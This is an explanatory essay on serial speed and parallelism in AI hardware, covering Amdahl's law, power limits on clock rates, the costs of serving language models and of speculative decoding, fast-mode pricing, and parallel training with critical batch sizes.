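# Speed and parallelism in AI hardware, and what they mean for AI capability

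## Serial speed, parallel scale and why chips became parallel

AI hardware is the equipment that developers use to train and run AI models. It consists mostly of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed to draw images, together with their memory and the links between them. The same chips can run many copies of a model at once, or fewer copies that are each faster. The tradeoff between copies and speed depends on memory, communication between chips and electric power, and it is rarely proportional. This tradeoff affects both what AI can do and what it costs, because some problems can be solved by many copies working in parallel at ordinary speed, while others require a long chain of steps that must be done in order.

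In a bakery, a cake has to be mixed, baked, cooled and iced in that order, which takes, say, two hours. Those two hours are the latency, the time between the start of an operation and its result. Serial speed is how fast one chain of dependent steps runs, here two steps an hour. Throughput is the total work done in a given time across all jobs. A lone baker who makes one cake at a time has a throughput of half a cake an hour. If the owner hires nine more bakers and buys nine more ovens, throughput rises tenfold, to five cakes an hour, but a customer who orders a cake still waits two hours unless the steps themselves get faster. For a language model, which writes text in small units called tokens (often parts of words), serial speed is the number of tokens per second within a single answer, and throughput is the number of tokens per second across all users' answers.

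### How far more processors can help

Extra processors speed up only the part of a job that can be divided among them. Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, made the classic argument for this while defending the single fast processor against proposals to wire many processors together. He observed that about 40 per cent of the instructions in production runs at the time went on what he called data management housekeeping, which seemed to be sequential by nature. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share, but that cutting it to a third of its size was highly improbable. The remaining housekeeping alone would limit a parallel machine to between five and seven times the sequential rate.

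Later writers turned the argument into a formula, Amdahl's law. Let p be the share of a job, measured in running time on one processor, that divides perfectly among n processors. If the job takes one unit of time on a single processor, then on n of them the serial remainder still takes 1 − p and the rest takes p/n, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

With p = 0.95 and 20 processors, the denominator is 0.05 + 0.0475, and the job runs about 10 times as fast. As n grows, p/n shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches, but never exceeds, 1/(1 − p), which is 20 here.

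| Share of the job that divides | 20 processors | 100 processors | 1,000 processors | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 95% | 10.3 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |

A single processor that is a hundred times as fast escapes the ceiling because it shortens the serial part too. A fast processor can therefore replace many parallel ones by doing the pieces in turn, but parallel processors can replace a fast one only where the work can be divided. However, the faster processor may not exist yet. *Moore's Law*, a page of teaching notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, gives an example from the years of steady progress: someone who needed a computation to run ten times faster than any single processor allowed could wait six to eight years for a better one, or divide the work among ten systems immediately.

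Two decades after Amdahl's paper, *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported results from Sandia National Laboratories that seemed to contradict Amdahl's law. Three programs, which simulated stress in a beam, surface waves and unstable fluid flow, had serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8 per cent. Amdahl's formula limits such programs to speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200 on 1,024 processors, but the laboratory reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021.

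The explanation is that the problem had grown with the machine. Scientists who get a bigger computer seldom rerun yesterday's problem in less time. They refine the grid or add detail until the run again takes as long as they are willing to wait, and the extra work falls almost entirely in the part that divides. So Gustafson held the running time fixed, where Amdahl had held the problem fixed. If s′ is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine, and N the number of processors, then

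scaled speed-up = N + (1 − N) × s′

With a serial share of 5 per cent, Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of about 19 on 20 processors and about 950 on 1,000, with no upper limit. The two formulas are consistent because they measure different things. Gustafson's measures how much more work fits into an hour, which doesn't help anyone who wants the answer to one fixed question sooner. Even in simulation, enlarging the problem doesn't always avoid the serial limit, because a finer grid often requires shorter time steps. Each step needs the results of the one before, so the bigger problem can also have a longer serial chain.

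### Why clock rates stopped rising

For a long time most computer buyers could ignore all this, because single processors kept getting faster. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) puts the gain at about 10,000-fold over the 1980s and 1990s, without a substantial rise in cost or power use. Much of the gain came from speeding up the clock, the signal that paces a processor's steps.

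Power put an end to that. The power that a chip spends on switching, its dynamic power, is roughly

P = C·V²·f

where C is the capacitance of the circuit (how much charge its wires and gates hold per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock rate. Each time a gate, the basic switch of a logic circuit, changes state, the chip has to fill or empty a small store of charge. That costs energy in proportion to C·V², and f determines how often it happens. Because the voltage enters as a square, halving it cuts the power to a quarter.

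Chipmakers used to lower the voltage of transistors as they shrank them. Under the rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues set out in 1974, as restated by the National Research Council, every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, is divided by a factor κ, typically 1.4 for each new generation of chips. A gate then takes up 1/κ² of its former area, so twice as many fit, and it switches κ times faster. Each switch uses 1/κ³ of the energy, because capacitance falls by a factor of κ and the square of the voltage by κ². Power per square millimetre is therefore multiplied by κ² × κ × 1/κ³ = 1, so it stays the same. Under Dennard scaling, chipmakers got twice the gates at 1.4 times the clock rate for the same heat.

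It broke down in the mid-2000s because of leakage. A transistor that is off blocks current with an energy barrier, and its threshold voltage measures the height of that barrier. Heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross anyway, and this leakage current grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts cut from the threshold. At the old thresholds of around 800 millivolts, the leakage was too small to matter. By the generation of chips labelled 90-nanometre, it had begun to affect the power of the whole chip, and thresholds could fall little further. The supply voltage had to stay up too, because a transistor's speed depends on the gap between the two voltages. With the supply voltage V fixed, a shrink divides the energy per switch by κ instead of κ³, and a full chip at the faster clock rate gives off twice the heat of its predecessor.

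Designers had little room left to compensate for this. Through the 1990s they had raised clock rates faster than the transistors themselves improved, by fitting less logic into each tick, and by the early 2000s the hottest chips were close to the limit of air cooling, about 130 watts. The National Research Council, which used clock rate as its measure of single-processor performance, found growth of about 100-fold per decade before 2004 and forecast about twofold per decade from then to 2020. The magazine Asterisk describes clock speeds as flat since 2004. Either way, they have stayed near a few gigahertz, or a few billion ticks a second.

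Transistors kept getting smaller, so chipmakers could fit more of them on a chip. Using the extra transistors to make a single processor more complex was inefficient, because by a rule of thumb at Intel, doubling the transistors raised performance by only about 50 per cent. Chipmakers instead used them to add more cores, each a processor in its own right.

The power formula shows why this works. Two cores at half the clock rate do the same total work as one core at the full rate. At the same voltage they would also draw the same power, because they have twice the capacitance and half the frequency. But a slower clock gives every gate more time to switch, so the designer can lower the voltage, and power falls with the square of the voltage. Vesterbacka, in the lecture slides *Low Power Electronics*, gives the example of a circuit that starts at 5 volts. Doubling the hardware allows 2.9 volts,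 or 0.58 of the original, and the extra wiring raises the capacitance to 2.15 times its old value. Power falls to 2.15 × 0.58² × 0.5, or about 0.36 of what it was, for the same throughput. The parallel version takes up 3.4 times the area, and each operation takes twice as long. Present-day chips start from about one volt or less, much nearer the threshold voltage, so designers can't lower the voltage as far, and the saving is smaller.

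Real processors followed a similar curve as they got faster. According to the National Research Council, power consumption across Intel's designs from the i486 to the Pentium 4 rose in proportion to performance to the exponent 1.73, after adjusting for better manufacturing. A core about six times as fast used 23 times the power. The same power could run 23 of the slow cores, which would have nearly four times the throughput of the fast one on perfectly divisible work. By Amdahl's law, the 23 slow cores would finish a single job first only if more than about 87 per cent of it could be divided among them. This comparison favours the slow cores because it leaves out the power used by memory and the connections between cores.

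Plenty of software in 2011 fell short of such a figure, or nobody knew how to reach it. The National Research Council knew of no alternative to parallel systems and no compelling general way to program them, and it judged that converting sequential code to run in parallel was exceedingly difficult. Neural networks, the family of programs that includes language models, turned out to suit parallel hardware unusually well. Most of their arithmetic consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and thousands of those multiplications don't depend on one another, so a GPU can do them side by side on its thousands of simple arithmetic units.

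### How a language model produces text

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model has many billions of them. To answer a prompt, the software cuts the text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists go through the model's layers in order, often several dozen, and each layer multiplies them by its own tables of weights. The last layer's output gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again at the first layer. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. It normally produces one new token per request, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 1,000 passes.

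Each new token also depends on the text before it. In a step called attention, a layer compares the newest token with stored intermediate results for every earlier one. These stored results are called the KV cache (for "keys" and "values"). With the cache, the chip doesn't have to reprocess the whole text on every pass, but it must read the stored results again for every new token, and the cache grows with the text.

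The weights of a large model fill many gigabytes, but the very fast memory on the processor chip itself, called SRAM, holds only tens or hundreds of megabytes on a typical GPU. The weights therefore usually sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor, and the processor fetches them again on each forward pass.

Suppose a model with 70 billion one-byte weights runs on a chip that can move 3.5 trillion bytes a second between its memory and its arithmetic units, a rate called memory bandwidth. The chip has to read the weights for each token, which takes 20 milliseconds, so it can generate a single answer at no more than 50 tokens a second, even before counting the time to read the KV cache. Each token needs about two operations per weight, or 140 billion in all. If the chip performs a quadrillion operations a second, it finishes them in 0.14 milliseconds. With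 only one request to serve, the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time, so raising their clock rate would barely speed up the answer. Many recent models use only part of their weights for each token, which shortens the read but still leaves the arithmetic units mostly idle.

Over twenty years, according to Asterisk, arithmetic speed rose 90,000-fold while the bandwidth of ordinary memory chips rose 30-fold. HBM eases the bandwidth shortage by stacking memory chips and giving them many more connections to the processor. Asterisk reported that the most advanced HBM cost about 40 times as much per gigabyte as conventional memory.

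Much of the work in a forward pass can be done in parallel. Within a layer, the separate multiplications can run at once on thousands of arithmetic units, or on several chips that each hold a share of the weights. Using several chips also raises serial speed, because they read from their memories at the same time, up to the point where the time they take to exchange results outweighs the gain.

Chips can also process many requests in parallel. Once a chip has fetched a layer's weights, it can apply them to a whole batch of requests from different users, although each request still needs its own KV cache. Batching uses arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle. This is the kind of gain Gustafson described, since the chip produces more answers in the same time but doesn't finish any of them sooner. Large batches slow each answer down, which is one reason faster serving costs more per token.

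A model can also process a prompt in parallel, because all the tokens are available from the start and each layer can process them together. This lets a model read a long document much faster than it can write one of the same length.

A model's layers have to run one after another because each takes the previous layer's output as its input. Tokens also have to be generated in order, because each depends on the ones before it. Operators can partly get around this by having a small model guess several tokens ahead and the large model check the guesses in one pass, but the gain depends on how many guesses are right. Without this technique, a model with 80 layers that writes 1,000 tokens must run about 80,000 layer steps in sequence. A thousand times as many chips could generate a thousand such answers at once, but each answer would still take about 80,000 sequential steps.

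## Serving a language model on GPUs and what extra speed costs

A company that serves a language model on GPUs has to choose a batch size and how many GPUs will share each copy of the model. These choices largely determine how fast each answer appears and how much each token costs to produce.

### One GPU and its best batch size

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, starts with the simplest case: one GPU, short texts, and a model that uses all of its weights for every token. Ege Erdil, who wrote the paper at the research institute Epoch AI, puts the time per token at

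time per token = max( p·N / B , 2·N·b / C )

Here N is the number of weights, p the number of bytes per weight, B the memory bandwidth, b the batch size and C the number of operations the chip can do per second. The first term is the time to read all the weights once. The second is the time to do the arithmetic, at two operations per weight for each request in the batch. Only the larger term matters, because the chip can fetch the next weights while it computes with the ones it already has.

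The batch size appears only in the second term. Extra requests therefore cost no speed at all until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, which happens when

b* = p·C / (2·B)

For the chip in the earlier example, which does a quadrillion operations and reads 3.5 trillion bytes a second, b* is about 143 with one-byte weights. The 70-billion-weight model that generated 50 tokens a second for one customer could generate 50 a second for each of 143 customers, or about 7,100 in total. With 286 customers, each would get 25 tokens a second and the total would stay the same. A batch of 14 would use about ten times as much GPU time per token as a batch of 143, and each customer would get tokens no faster. The number of weights cancels out of the formula, so b* depends only on the chip and the number format.

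Real services also have to process prompts and read the KV cache, which changes the result. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) applies the same larger-of-two rule to Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, served on a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GPUs. While the rack generates answers for some customers, its spare arithmetic units process the prompts of others. With 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, total output stops rising at about 870 simultaneous users per rack. With 25,000-token prompts, it stops rising at about 130, because attention arithmetic grows faster with length than memory traffic does.

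In Erdil's simplest case, a single GPU offers no tradeoff between speed and cost. With a batch size below b*, the operator pays more per token without generating tokens any faster, and raising it above b* makes customers wait longer at the same cost per token. To go faster, the operator has to split the weights across more GPUs so that they can be read in less time.

### Steinhardt's rule

In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued from the geometry of matrix multiplication that speed gained this way should be cheap. Suppose a layer multiplies a table of weights with M rows and K columns by a batch of b lists of K numbers each. The work can be represented as a box with sides M, K and b. The volume of the box, M·K·b, corresponds to the amount of arithmetic. The areas of its faces correspond to the numbers the chip has to move: M·K weights, K·b inputs and M·b outputs.

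Suppose we cut the box in half along all three sides and give each of the eight pieces to its own GPU. Each GPU does an eighth of the arithmetic but moves a quarter of the numbers, because halving both sides of a face quarters its area. If moving numbers is the bottleneck, each GPU finishes in a quarter of the time. The eight GPUs together then use twice as much GPU time, so the customer pays double and gets the answer four times as fast.

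The operator can repeat the cut to use 64 GPUs, which gives the answer 16 times as fast at four times the cost. In general, running k² times as fast takes k³ times as many GPUs and multiplies the cost per token by k. An operator who already has the GPUs could replace 125 ordinary copies of a model with one copy that runs 25 times as fast.

Steinhardt used exactly that exchange in a 2023 forecast of what language models would be like in 2030. His median guess was that they would process words about five times as fast as a person thinks. Anyone willing to pay five times as much per operation, he estimated, could raise this to 125 times human speed. (He also estimated how many copies could run at once, which bears on how far AI workers can divide up research.)

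He knew that delays would stop the process at some point, but he left them out of the rule. He estimated them at one or two microseconds per multiplication and thought they might grow as the blocks got smaller. Allowing for realistic inefficiency, he estimated that a cluster of A100s, the Nvidia GPUs of the time, could complete a forward pass of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model, in about 0.7 milliseconds. That would be some 1,400 tokens a second for a single answer, far faster than anyone was serving models of that size on GPUs.

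### Why communication sets a top speed

Erdil argues in his paper that companies don't serve models at such speeds because the delays Steinhardt set aside grow with the number of GPUs.

When several GPUs share one table of weights, each ends up with only part of every sum. They have to exchange these partial sums and add them up before the next multiplication can start, a step that engineers call an all-reduce. The amount of data may be tiny, but a message still takes time to cross each link. Erdil's toy model assumes about one microsecond per hop on Nvidia hardware. If G GPUs divide the weights along both sides of the table, about √G of them take part in each all-reduce. In a ring, the partial sums need √G − 1 hops to come together and as many again to distribute the total. For a model with L layers, r all-reduces per layer and a delay of h per hop,

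time per token = 2·L·r·h·(√G − 1) + p·N / (G·B)

The second term is the time to read the weights, now divided among G GPUs. Arithmetic drops out because the toy model sets the batch at b*, where it takes no longer than the reading. As G rises, the second term shrinks towards zero while the first keeps growing, so the total has a minimum. Setting the derivative to zero gives

G* = ( p·N / (L·r·h·B) )^(2/3)

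Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers. Erdil counts four all-reduces per layer, since a standard layer has four multiplications that must run in order. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, the model's weights take up 140 billion bytes. One H100, the Nvidia GPU in Erdil's examples, reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it would take 41.8 milliseconds to read the weights if they fitted in its memory, which they don't. L·r·h is 80 × 4 × 1 microsecond, or 0.32 milliseconds, so the best number of GPUs is (41.8 / 0.32)^(2/3), or about 26. With 26 GPUs, communication takes 2.6 milliseconds and reading takes 1.6. Each token then takes 4.2 milliseconds, which gives about 236 tokens a second. Erdil's table has 234 because it uses a slightly lower bandwidth.

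The formula gives these results for other numbers of GPUs:

| GPUs sharing the model | Communication (ms) | Reading weights (ms) | Tokens per second | GPU time per token (4 GPUs = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 10.4 | 90 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 156 | 1.2 |
| 26 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 236 | 2.5 |
| 64 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 195 | 7.4 |
| 256 | 9.6 | 0.2 | 102 | 56 |

Going from 4 GPUs to 8 raises speed by more than 70 per cent for about 15 per cent more GPU time per token, which is a better trade-off than Steinhardt's rule gives. Going from 8 to 26 raises speed by only half and more than doubles the GPU time per token. Beyond 26, adding GPUs slows the model down and uses still more GPU time per token. The maximum speed for this model on these chips is therefore about 236 tokens a second, unless someone shortens the delays or changes the way the model generates text.

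Speeds on the market in 2024 were roughly in line with the toy model. Erdil cites Artificial Analysis, a company that measures AI services. Its fastest results on Nvidia GPUs were about 150 tokens a second for Llama 3 70B, at 90 cents per million tokens, and about 400 for the smaller Llama 3 8B, at 20 cents. The toy model's limits are 234 and 966, so real services were within a factor of two and a half of them. Steinhardt's estimate for a model the size of Llama 3 70B was about nine times the speed on sale, even though it assumed an older chip.

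### How the top speed scales

For large models, the minimum time per token is approximately

3 · (L·r·h)^(2/3) · (p·N / B)^(1/3)

Top speed is proportional to the cube root of the memory bandwidth B. Doubling B raises top speed by only about 26 per cent, because communication makes up more of the total time once reading from memory takes less. Halving the delay per hop raises top speed by about 59 per cent. Erdil concludes that for short texts, the delays between GPUs limit speed more than memory bandwidth does. A model running on a single GPU has no such delays, so memory bandwidth matters more there.

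Halving the bytes per weight has the same effect as doubling the bandwidth, a gain of about 26 per cent. Adding layers slows the model more than widening them does, because each extra layer adds its own all-reduces to the chain, while the extra work in a wider layer is divided among the GPUs.

Speed also falls with model size, though less than proportionally. In the model families Erdil considers, the number of layers grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights, N. Putting that into the formula gives factors of N^(1/6) from the layers and N^(1/3) from reading the weights, so the time per token grows as the square root of N. A model with four times as many weights should run at half the speed.

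Erdil checks the square-root rule in two ways. Given 400 tokens a second for Llama 3 8B, the rule predicts 135 for a model with 70 billion weights and 56 for one with 405 billion, and he finds both consistent with the leading services of 2024. Google researchers reported in 2022 that the company's PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Given the 4 milliseconds for the smallest, the rule predicts 11 and 33 for the larger two. The agreement is good for such a simple formula, but Erdil warns against making too much of it, because the toy model leaves out several things that should slow big models further, and these seem to cancel out.

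There is less evidence for the cube-root rule. Erdil's main check uses Groq, a company whose chips hold the weights in SRAM. These chips have about 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, so under the rule they should be about 2.9 times as fast, the cube root of 24. In 2024 Groq served the same models two to three times as fast as the quickest GPU service. But the two kinds of chip also differ in many other ways, so this one comparison can't establish the exponent.

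### What the toy model leaves out

Starting an all-reduce takes about 6.8 microseconds with Nvidia's low-latency software, before the first hop. Launching the program for each multiplication takes about 4 more. Llama 3 70B needs 320 of each for every token, so these fixed delays alone add up to about 3.5 milliseconds, nearly as much as the toy model's total of 4.2 milliseconds. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a plain summary of Erdil's work, mentions that another of Nvidia's communication methods takes about 30 microseconds per all-reduce on a machine with eight H100s, even if the GPUs have only one byte to add up.

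The toy model also assumes that the links between GPUs can carry any amount of data at once, but traffic grows with the batch because every request has its own partial sums. With 100 requests per GPU and lists of 10,000 numbers, Erdil calculates that the data add about 16 microseconds to each all-reduce. An operator who wants speed therefore has to cut the batch below b*. Each reading of the weights then serves fewer requests, which accounts for most of the extra cost of fast service. Without the limit on the links, the fastest set-up would cost only about three times as much per token as the arithmetic alone, a result that Erdil calls unrealistic.

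His full model includes these delays and limits, and assumes that chips reach 70 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 75 per cent of their rated bandwidth. It gives a top speed of 152 tokens a second for Llama 3 70B with one-byte weights on 24 H100s. The toy formula gives about 310 for the same case.

Long texts add a cost that larger batches don't reduce. Each request has its own KV cache, so the amount of cache to read grows in proportion to the batch size. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, an open model with 123 billion weights that caches about 360 kilobytes per token of text. After 100,000 tokens, the GPUs must read 36 gigabytes of cache for each new token of a single answer. The weights take up 244 gigabytes, so with more than about seven such requests in the batch, the caches take longer to read than the weights. At 2 dollars an hour for an H100, reading the cache alone costs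 about 6 dollars per million new tokens at any batch size. DeepSeek-V3, whose design compresses the cache, stores about 60 kilobytes per token and avoids most of this cost.

Many recent models consist partly of "experts", which are blocks of weights. Each token uses only a few of them. Batching requests to such a model still makes each token much cheaper, but even on a single GPU it slows the answers down from the second request on, because the GPU has to read more weights per pass. Suppose each token uses one thirty-second of the expert weights. A lone request then needs only about 3 per cent of them per pass. In a batch of 100, different requests use different experts, so the GPU reads about 96 per cent of them.

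Newer measurements support Erdil's emphasis on delays. Epoch AI fitted its 2026 model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, a close relative of K2.6, on Nvidia GPUs. The best fit had a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token, whatever the batch size. A GB200 rack could in theory read Kimi K2.5's 500 gigabytes of weights in 0.9 milliseconds. At the 30 per cent of rated bandwidth that the fit also found, this would take about 2.9 milliseconds, still less than the fixed delay. That delay includes communication, scheduling and uneven loads among the experts, so the fit doesn't show how much communication alone contributes. The delay limits a single answer to about 200 tokens a second when each pass yields one token, and more memory bandwidth wouldn't raise that limit.

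### Speculative decoding

In 2024, the fastest commercial service for Llama 3 70B was faster for its price than should have been possible under the full model in Erdil's paper, even with one-byte weights. Erdil concluded that the provider must have been generating more than one token per forward pass, most likely with speculative decoding.

Speculative decoding works because a model can check many tokens at once, even though it can write only one at a time. A small, fast model first guesses the next few tokens, say five. The large model then processes all five in a single pass, as if they were part of a prompt, which gives its own probability for each. The software goes through the guesses in order. If the large model gives a token probability P and the small model gave it Q, the software keeps the token with probability P/Q, or always if P is at least as large as Q. At the first rejection,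 it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement from a corrected distribution, which favours tokens to which the small model gave too little probability. The small model then starts guessing again from there.

The rule for accepting and replacing tokens gives every possible text exactly the same probability as if the large model had written it alone, so customers get the same quality sooner.

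If each guess survives with probability a, and the small model makes g guesses per round, then one round yields on average

(1 − a^g) / (1 − a)

tokens. Erdil estimated acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. With a = 0.8 and five guesses, a round yields about 3.4 tokens. Using the toy model's top speeds, a pass of Llama 3 70B takes 4.3 milliseconds and a pass of Llama 3 8B takes 1.0, so the round lasts about 9.4 milliseconds. That works out at 2.8 milliseconds per token, one and a half times as fast as without guessing.

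However many tokens the small model guesses, a round can't yield more than 1/(1 − a) tokens on average, where a is the acceptance rate. At a rate of 0.8, the limit is five. This limit has the same form as the maximum speedup in Amdahl's law, with the acceptance rate in place of the fraction of the work that can run in parallel. The small model also has to write its guesses one after another, so each extra guess adds time to the round.

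In his full model, Erdil puts the gain at 66 per cent for Llama 3 70B and about 100 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B, at the same cost per token. The larger model gains more because the small one is much faster by comparison. With the set-ups he recommends, the 70B model gains less, going from 69 to 95 tokens a second, while the 405B model doubles its speed from 35 to 71, at a cost about 12 per cent higher.

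By 2026 speculative decoding had improved. Epoch AI estimates that the best current methods make the writing stage three times faster at a fixed batch size. Throughput over whole requests rises by a factor of 1.6 to 2, because the technique doesn't speed up prompt processing. The gain also depends on having idle arithmetic units. Checking five guesses takes about five times the arithmetic of writing one token, but this adds no time if the chip would otherwise be waiting for memory. When a batch is large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, the work of checking rejected guesses is wasted. Operators who use speculative decoding therefore tend to run smaller batches.

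### What AI companies charge for speed

Several AI companies now sell the same model at two speeds, which allows a rough test of both theories. On 7 February 2026 Anthropic released a fast mode for its model Claude Opus 4.6. It offered up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second, according to an early version of Anthropic's documentation page *Fast mode*. The page's Korean edition, *빠른 모드*, lists the price as six times the standard rate, or 30 dollars per million input tokens and 150 per million output tokens. Standard service cost 5 and 25 dollars, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. Some accounts give a multiple of three because a launch discount halved the fast price until 16 February (Willison 2026, *Claude*).

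With Opus 4.8, Anthropic cut the price of fast mode from six times the standard rate to twice the standard rate, for the same claimed speed-up. The fast rate fell to 10 and 50 dollars while the standard rate stayed at 5 and 25, according to the company's launch post as quoted in *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*, a page on the website FindSkill. In November 2026 Anthropic was charging 8 and 40 dollars for fast mode on the newer Opus 5.5 and 16 and 80 on Fable 5.2, still for a speed-up of at most 2.5 times.

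OpenAI's prices have moved in the same direction. According to OpenAI's *Speed*, its coding tool Codex offered 1.5 times the speed for 2.5 times the usage credits with GPT-5.5 and twice the credits with GPT-5.4. At the end of July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode*, the company renamed its paid priority service "Fast mode" and raised the speed for GPT-5.6 Sol to as much as 2.5 times the standard. The software vendor MindStudio lists GPT-6 Astra's fast mode at about 2.5 times the speed for roughly double the price, though OpenAI doesn't guarantee any particular speed for it.

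Almost all of these speeds are the sellers' own figures, usually preceded by "up to". The software company WorkOS ran one coding task four times on each of several OpenAI services. On OpenAI's service for programmers, the priority tier (since renamed) had a median speed of 56.0 tokens a second, against 39.2 for the standard tier, and finished the task 1.47 times as fast. WorkOS calculated from list prices that the priority tier cost 1.9 times as much. Codex in fast mode ran at 39.4 tokens a second, about the same as the standard tier, and standard Codex was the slowest, at 28.1. A speed multiple therefore depends a good deal on how slow the seller's ordinary service is. Four runs per service is a small sample, but independent measurements are scarce.

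The last column of the table shows what Steinhardt's rule would give a customer for the same extra money.

| Service | Speed-up | Price multiple | Speed-up by Steinhardt's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | up to 2.5 | 6 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | up to 2.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5, fast mode | 1.5 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4, fast mode | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
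| GPT-6 Astra, fast mode | about 2.5 | about 2 | about 4 |
| OpenAI priority service, as measured | 1.47 | 1.9 | 3.6 |

Every service charges more for speed than the rule predicts, though the more recent ones come much closer. By the rule, a 2.5-fold speed-up should cost 1.6 times as much, and Anthropic's twofold price for Opus 4.8 isn't far from that. However, prices don't always track the cost of GPU time. Anthropic cut the multiple from six to two without changing the speed it advertised, so at least one of the two must have reflected something else, such as scarce capacity, the profit margin or better software. Anthropic also doesn't disclose how it achieves the speed. It describes fast mode only as a faster configuration of the same model that mainly increases the rate of output rather than shortening the wait for the first token. That would fit smaller batches, more GPUs per copy or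 more speculative decoding, all of which speed up generating output more than reading the prompt. The blogger mlechner, in *The Economics of LLM Inference*, attributes the speed of such services to batch size and priority in the queue, which is a reasonable guess.

Current prices also fit Erdil's analysis poorly. To match 2024 prices, he had to assume that customers valued a token roughly in proportion to the cube of its speed, and that providers chose the speed that maximized speed cubed divided by price. If so, running 2.5 times as fast must have cost at least 2.5³, or about 16, times as much. Otherwise, providers would have made the faster service their standard one. Anthropic and OpenAI now charge about double for faster service. Their standard services may run at slower, cheaper settings than those Erdil looked at, which would leave more room to speed them up. Newer racks, with 72 GPUs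 on fast links, have probably also made speed cheaper.

The evidence favours Erdil on whether there is a limit. Both companies' fast modes stop at 2.5 times the standard speed. If Steinhardt's rule held over a wide range, a company could offer ten times the speed for little more than three times the price, and customers who already pay double for 2.5 times the speed would presumably buy it. OpenAI has shown that it sees a market for much higher speeds by previewing GPT-5.6 Sol at 14 times the standard speed (Vaughan, 2026, *GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast Preview*). However, it runs that version on Cerebras chips, which keep the weights in on-chip memory, rather than on GPUs.

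## Training one model on very many chips

Developers can use far more chips in parallel to train one model than to write one answer. The training text already exists, so the model can process all the tokens of a document together, as it does with a prompt, and can process thousands of documents at the same time.

Training repeats one cycle. In a forward pass, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each position in a batch of text, and the software computes the loss, which measures how far these predictions were from the actual text. A backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. Finally, a rule called the optimizer uses the gradient to update the weights. The forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token and the backward pass about four, so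 training a model with N weights on D tokens takes roughly 6·N·D floating-point operations, or FLOP.

Two parts of this cycle stay serial however many chips the developer has. The layers must run in order, forwards and then backwards, and each update must start from the weights the previous update produced.

### Ways to divide the work

Data parallelism gives each group of GPUs its own copy of the model and its own share of the batch. Each group computes a gradient from its share, and an all-reduce combines the gradients so that every copy makes the same update. Each group receives only about two numbers per weight per update, almost regardless of how many groups there are, so data parallelism can work over relatively slow links. However, there can't be more groups than examples in the batch.

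Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications inside a layer across GPUs, as operators do when they serve one copy of a model on several GPUs. Training requires all-reduces in every layer during both the forward and backward passes, so the GPUs communicate many times per update. Developers therefore often keep tensor parallelism within a single server, where the links are fastest.

Pipeline parallelism divides a model's layers into stages and gives each stage to a different group of GPUs. Developers split each batch into microbatches that follow one another through the stages, so that several stages can work at once. If the whole batch went through ten stages together, only one stage would work at a time and each GPU would be idle 90 per cent of the time. With p stages and m microbatches, the idle share in a simple schedule is (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m), or 18 per cent for ten stages and forty microbatches.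 Newer schedules eliminate nearly all the idle time by postponing part of the backward pass, but they still need about twice as many microbatches as stages.

In models with experts, developers can also put different experts on different GPUs. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, there are no other ways to divide the multiplications that make up most of the work, and very large runs do best when they combine all these methods. Data and pipeline parallelism both split the batch, so the number of GPUs that can work efficiently on one model depends heavily on how large the batch can be.

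### The critical batch size

The gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the text. While the batch is small, doubling it makes each update so much more accurate that the model needs only half as many updates, and the total amount of data stays the same. Once the estimate is precise, a bigger batch mostly confirms what the developer already knew. The critical batch size marks the change from one regime to the other. A standard model of it, from 2018, is

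updates needed = K_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

tokens needed = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

where B is the batch size, K_min is the smallest number of updates that could reach a given loss with unlimited data, D_min is the smallest amount of data that could reach it with unlimited updates, and B_crit is D_min/K_min. At the critical size, the run needs twice the minimum of each. If the developer makes the batch four times as large again, the updates fall from 2 to 1.25 times their minimum, while the data rise from 2 to 5 times theirs. The run then has 37.5 per cent fewer serial steps and costs two and a half times as much.

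In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly on two open models, OLMo 1B and 7B. They took saved copies from different points in training, continued each one for 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that didn't noticeably worsen the loss. The critical size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. The curves for the two models were similar despite the sevenfold difference in size. When the team trained the smaller model with a batch that grew with the critical size, the model reached a slightly lower loss with 43 per cent fewer updates.

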